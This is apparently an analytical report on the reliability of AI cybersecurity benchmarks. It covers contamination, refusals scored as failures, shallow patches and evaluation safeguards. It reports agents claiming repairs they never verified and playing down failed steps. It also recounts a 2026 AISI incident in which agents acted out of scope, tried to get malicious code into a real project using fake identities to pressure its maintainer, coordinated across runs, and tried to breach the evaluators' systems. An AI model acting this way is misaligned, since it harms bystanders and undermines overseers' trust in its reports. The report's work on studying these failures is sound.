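Large token budgets may make such behaviour more common. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, that began to recognise the test after about 30 million tokens and searched for its specification. Evaluators now allow 50 or 100 million tokens on some security tasks, which leaves a stuck agent plenty of tokens to try shortcuts.

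### Answers a model already knows

Isolating the test environment doesn't help if the answers are in the model's training data. Boss of the SOC, the public investigation exercise, dates from 2017. Kassianik and colleagues blocked published solutions from their agents' web searches. To check what models had already learned, they also asked the questions without giving the models any tools or access to the logs. The models still answered a substantial share of the questions correctly, and the share varied by model.

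Models may have inferred some of those answers from a question's wording or the context supplied with it, rather than remembering them. Either way, the agent didn't need to investigate. The scores on this exercise are therefore a poor measure of how well an agent would investigate a new break-in, and differences between models may partly reflect what each one remembers. Memory might also help explain why extra spending barely raised some scores, because recalling an answer takes almost no work.

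CyberGym-E2E provides the main evidence on the other side. Shi and colleagues compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, the date at which its knowledge ends:

| Model and cost cap | Disclosed before the cutoff | Disclosed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cap | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

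None of the differences is statistically significant, and Shi and colleagues note that other security benchmarks, including Cybench and BountyBench, gave similar results. But the check can detect only a large effect, because few of the flaws are recent. The percentages and p-values imply about 69 recent flaws for Opus and 46 for GPT-5.2. With 46 flaws, GPT-5.2's score would have had to fall to about 9% for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The check would probably miss the effect of memory even if it accounted for almost half of GPT-5.2's successes.

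The Opus figures are more reassuring because the scores before and after the cutoff are nearly equal under both caps, but the 95% margin of error on each difference is 10 to 12 points. An evaluator would need about 130 recent flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%.

The scoring rule also hides some of the effect because it counts repairs of flaws other than the documented one. Many successful runs made such repairs, and remembering the documented flaw does not help with those. Counting only runs that repaired the documented flaw would be a more sensitive check, but it would leave even fewer successes to analyze.

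Comparing scores on flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff also can't separate memory from difficulty. If the newer flaws are easier to find, that could hide an advantage from memory on the older ones. The comparison can't detect the effect of practice on similar puzzles either. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a model trained on many such puzzles may score higher on new ones without becoming much better at security, and that model would do equally well on flaws from before and after the cutoff.

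The two findings are compatible. A model can learn a short answer to a Boss of the SOC question from a single published solution. CyberGym-E2E requires an input that crashes a large program and then a working repair, which are much harder to recall. Contamination is a serious concern for old exercises with short, fixed answers. The evidence of contamination is weak for tests that require a working demonstration, though nobody has ruled it out.

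### Refusals counted as failures

Refusals cause the largest known errors in the other direction. Besides Claude Fable 5, which refused every Cybench run before using a single tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% after refusing 106 of its 117 runs. The last column below, calculated from Kassianik and colleagues' figures, leaves the refusals out:

| Model | Refused, out of 117 runs | Success rate with refusals as failures | Successes in the remaining runs |
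|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.0% | 110 of 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | no runs |

Sol's success rate was far lower than those of Terra and Luna, the smaller models in its family, because of refusals rather than weaker security skills. It succeeded in every run it did not refuse. On the Boss of the SOC investigation, where it refused nothing, Sol scored 91.4% and Fable scored 88.4%. Sol also averaged 94% on Irregular's single network tasks.

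But leaving out refusals makes the models look too good. Sol may have attempted only the easier or more innocent-looking puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues also counted a run as a refusal only if it failed, so removing refusals removes only failures. Their software looked for phrases that express an apology or an inability to help, so it might have mistaken an agent that gave up for one that declined. It also ended a run at the first refusal it detected, although a second request might have worked.

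Both kinds of score are useful if the evaluator labels them correctly. A security team buying access to Fable needs to know that the model will refuse this kind of work, which the 0% score reflects. Someone judging how dangerous the model would be if an attacker stole it or got around its filters needs results with the safeguards switched off, which is how AISI runs its tests.

A deployed model's refusal rate can vary too, depending on the scaffold, as the university study showed. Access can also depend on the customer. Kassianik and colleagues reran the GPT-5.6 models after their account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, and they kept both sets of results. A published refusal rate should therefore be listed with the scaffold, account type and date.

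### Patches and reports that only look successful

A run can also pass all of the benchmark's checks and leave the software unsafe. In CyberGym-E2E, a small fraction of the successful patches were shallow. They added a check where the program crashed but did not fix the underlying defect, so a different input might still trigger it. Shi and colleagues count these patches as successes.

Their rule is still better than comparing each patch with the developers' own, which would reject the many sound patches that repair the same defect in a different place. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a language model to judge the quality of patches. A grader could also try several inputs that reach the same defect. Until one of these methods has been shown to work, a person should review an agent's patch before anyone installs it, as Shi and colleagues advise.

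Agents also report successes that they haven't checked. Shi and colleagues examined a sample of 200 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found failed runs in which the agent said it had repaired a flaw but had never verified the patch. In other failed runs, it emphasised the steps that had worked and played down those that had failed. These claims did not affect the benchmark scores, because a program determines them. A company that uses the same agent on its own code usually has no such program and may believe the agent's report.

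Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an invented example of another unsound success, in which an agent gets credit for a crash in its own testing code. CyberGym-E2E guards against this by running the agent's input on the original program. The opposite error is harder to detect. An agent that changes the software while exploring may accidentally remove a flaw and then miss it.

### The AISI incident

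In the most serious case of 2026, agents acted beyond the scope of a test. In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 out-of-scope actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs.

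In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

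The agents did not have to break out of anything to do this, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. This error can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions also acted out of scope.

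The incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models, though some commentators suspected one, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI is a government body that had to admit its own monitoring was inadequate, and it reports that GitHub, the site hosting the project, confirmed breaches of its terms of service.

The incident affects how to read scores, because a rule that checks only for the flag can give the same score to an agent that stays within scope and one that attacks a bystander along the way. Abdelnabi and colleagues had pointed out in the spring that no benchmark measured both whether an agent is effective at security work and whether it is safe to deploy.

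The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most statistics for repeated runs assume independence, which resetting the simulated network doesn't ensure if agents can leave notes for each other on the open internet.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation, where the agents could harm nobody. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

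Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that the test was fake, since the model might reason the same way about real people. The original incident supports their advice, because the maintainer was real.

Newer models did better in these investigations, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise more often that they are being tested. If recognition is the reason, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Not every newer model improved, either. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

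### What safer tests cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen and reviewed how it designs tests. Internet access used to be standard in its cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it each time.

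The change makes the tests less realistic because, as on Zero Energy, agents lose tools and documentation that a real attacker would have. This may lower their scores, but they also can't look up the solution. Nobody has measured the size of either effect on AISI's ranges, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Evaluators could recover some of the realism by putting copies of common tools and documentation inside the sealed network, or by allowing access only to an approved list of sites. DARPA's final similarly restricted its systems to approved resources. To measure how much the local copies affect the results, an evaluator could run the same agents on the same range with and without them. Either setup would still leave out anything that depends on real people, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, because a test can't safely include that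 unless the people are simulated or have agreed to take part.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best evidence is for isolated scoring, which means keeping the answers and grading software where the agent can't reach or change them. CyberGym-E2E locks its test files during grading and ignores what the agent says about its own success, so the false claims of repair received no credit. At AISI, an agent working on a task that a set-up error had made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, but it failed. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

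Isolation works only if someone sets it up correctly and keeps checking it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Set-up errors like this one and the unintended access in Zero Energy are common enough that evaluators should test the environment before the agent. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

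Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that an evaluator give agents $10,000 to find a way to cheat on the benchmark, and treat it as secure enough if they fail. The audit they cite suggests this would find weaknesses, but a newer model could succeed where an older one failed, so the evaluator would have to repeat the exercise. They also suggest planting hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a value turns up in the agent's work, the score is suspect. This takes little effort, but it only detects access to the places where someone has planted a value.

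Transcript review finds many problems that scores don't show, including the cheating attempts in AISI's tests, but it is less reliable for proving that nothing happened. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from agents with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is reassuring, but few evaluators have the resources for a search that large, and reviewing transcripts afterward can't stop an agent while it is causing harm.

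Asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace reading the transcript. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. When it did, a model sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

New tasks address contamination because a model cannot have memorized their answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend updating a security benchmark regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a price index. They give the example of intrusion-detection datasets that researchers kept using for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years. Because new tasks make it harder to compare scores over time, they also suggest keeping a stable set alongside the new one.

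CyberGym-E2E grew from 615 flaws to 920, which shows that a partly automated process can supply new tasks. People still have to check those tasks, and in the first batch an expert rejected 26% of the roughly 800 candidates that had passed the earlier stages. The method also depends on flaws that cause a crash. Cyber ranges have no comparable supply of new tasks.

Readers need to know the budget to interpret a low score, since the cap alone can change it by 10 points. Publishing the budget doesn't prevent cheating or refusals, however. Other conditions also changed results in 2026, so reporting the number of refusals, the state of the safeguards, the agent's internet access and the number of out-of-scope actions helps readers judge whether a score is likely to be too high or too low. The run records already contain all of this information, so publishing it takes very little work.
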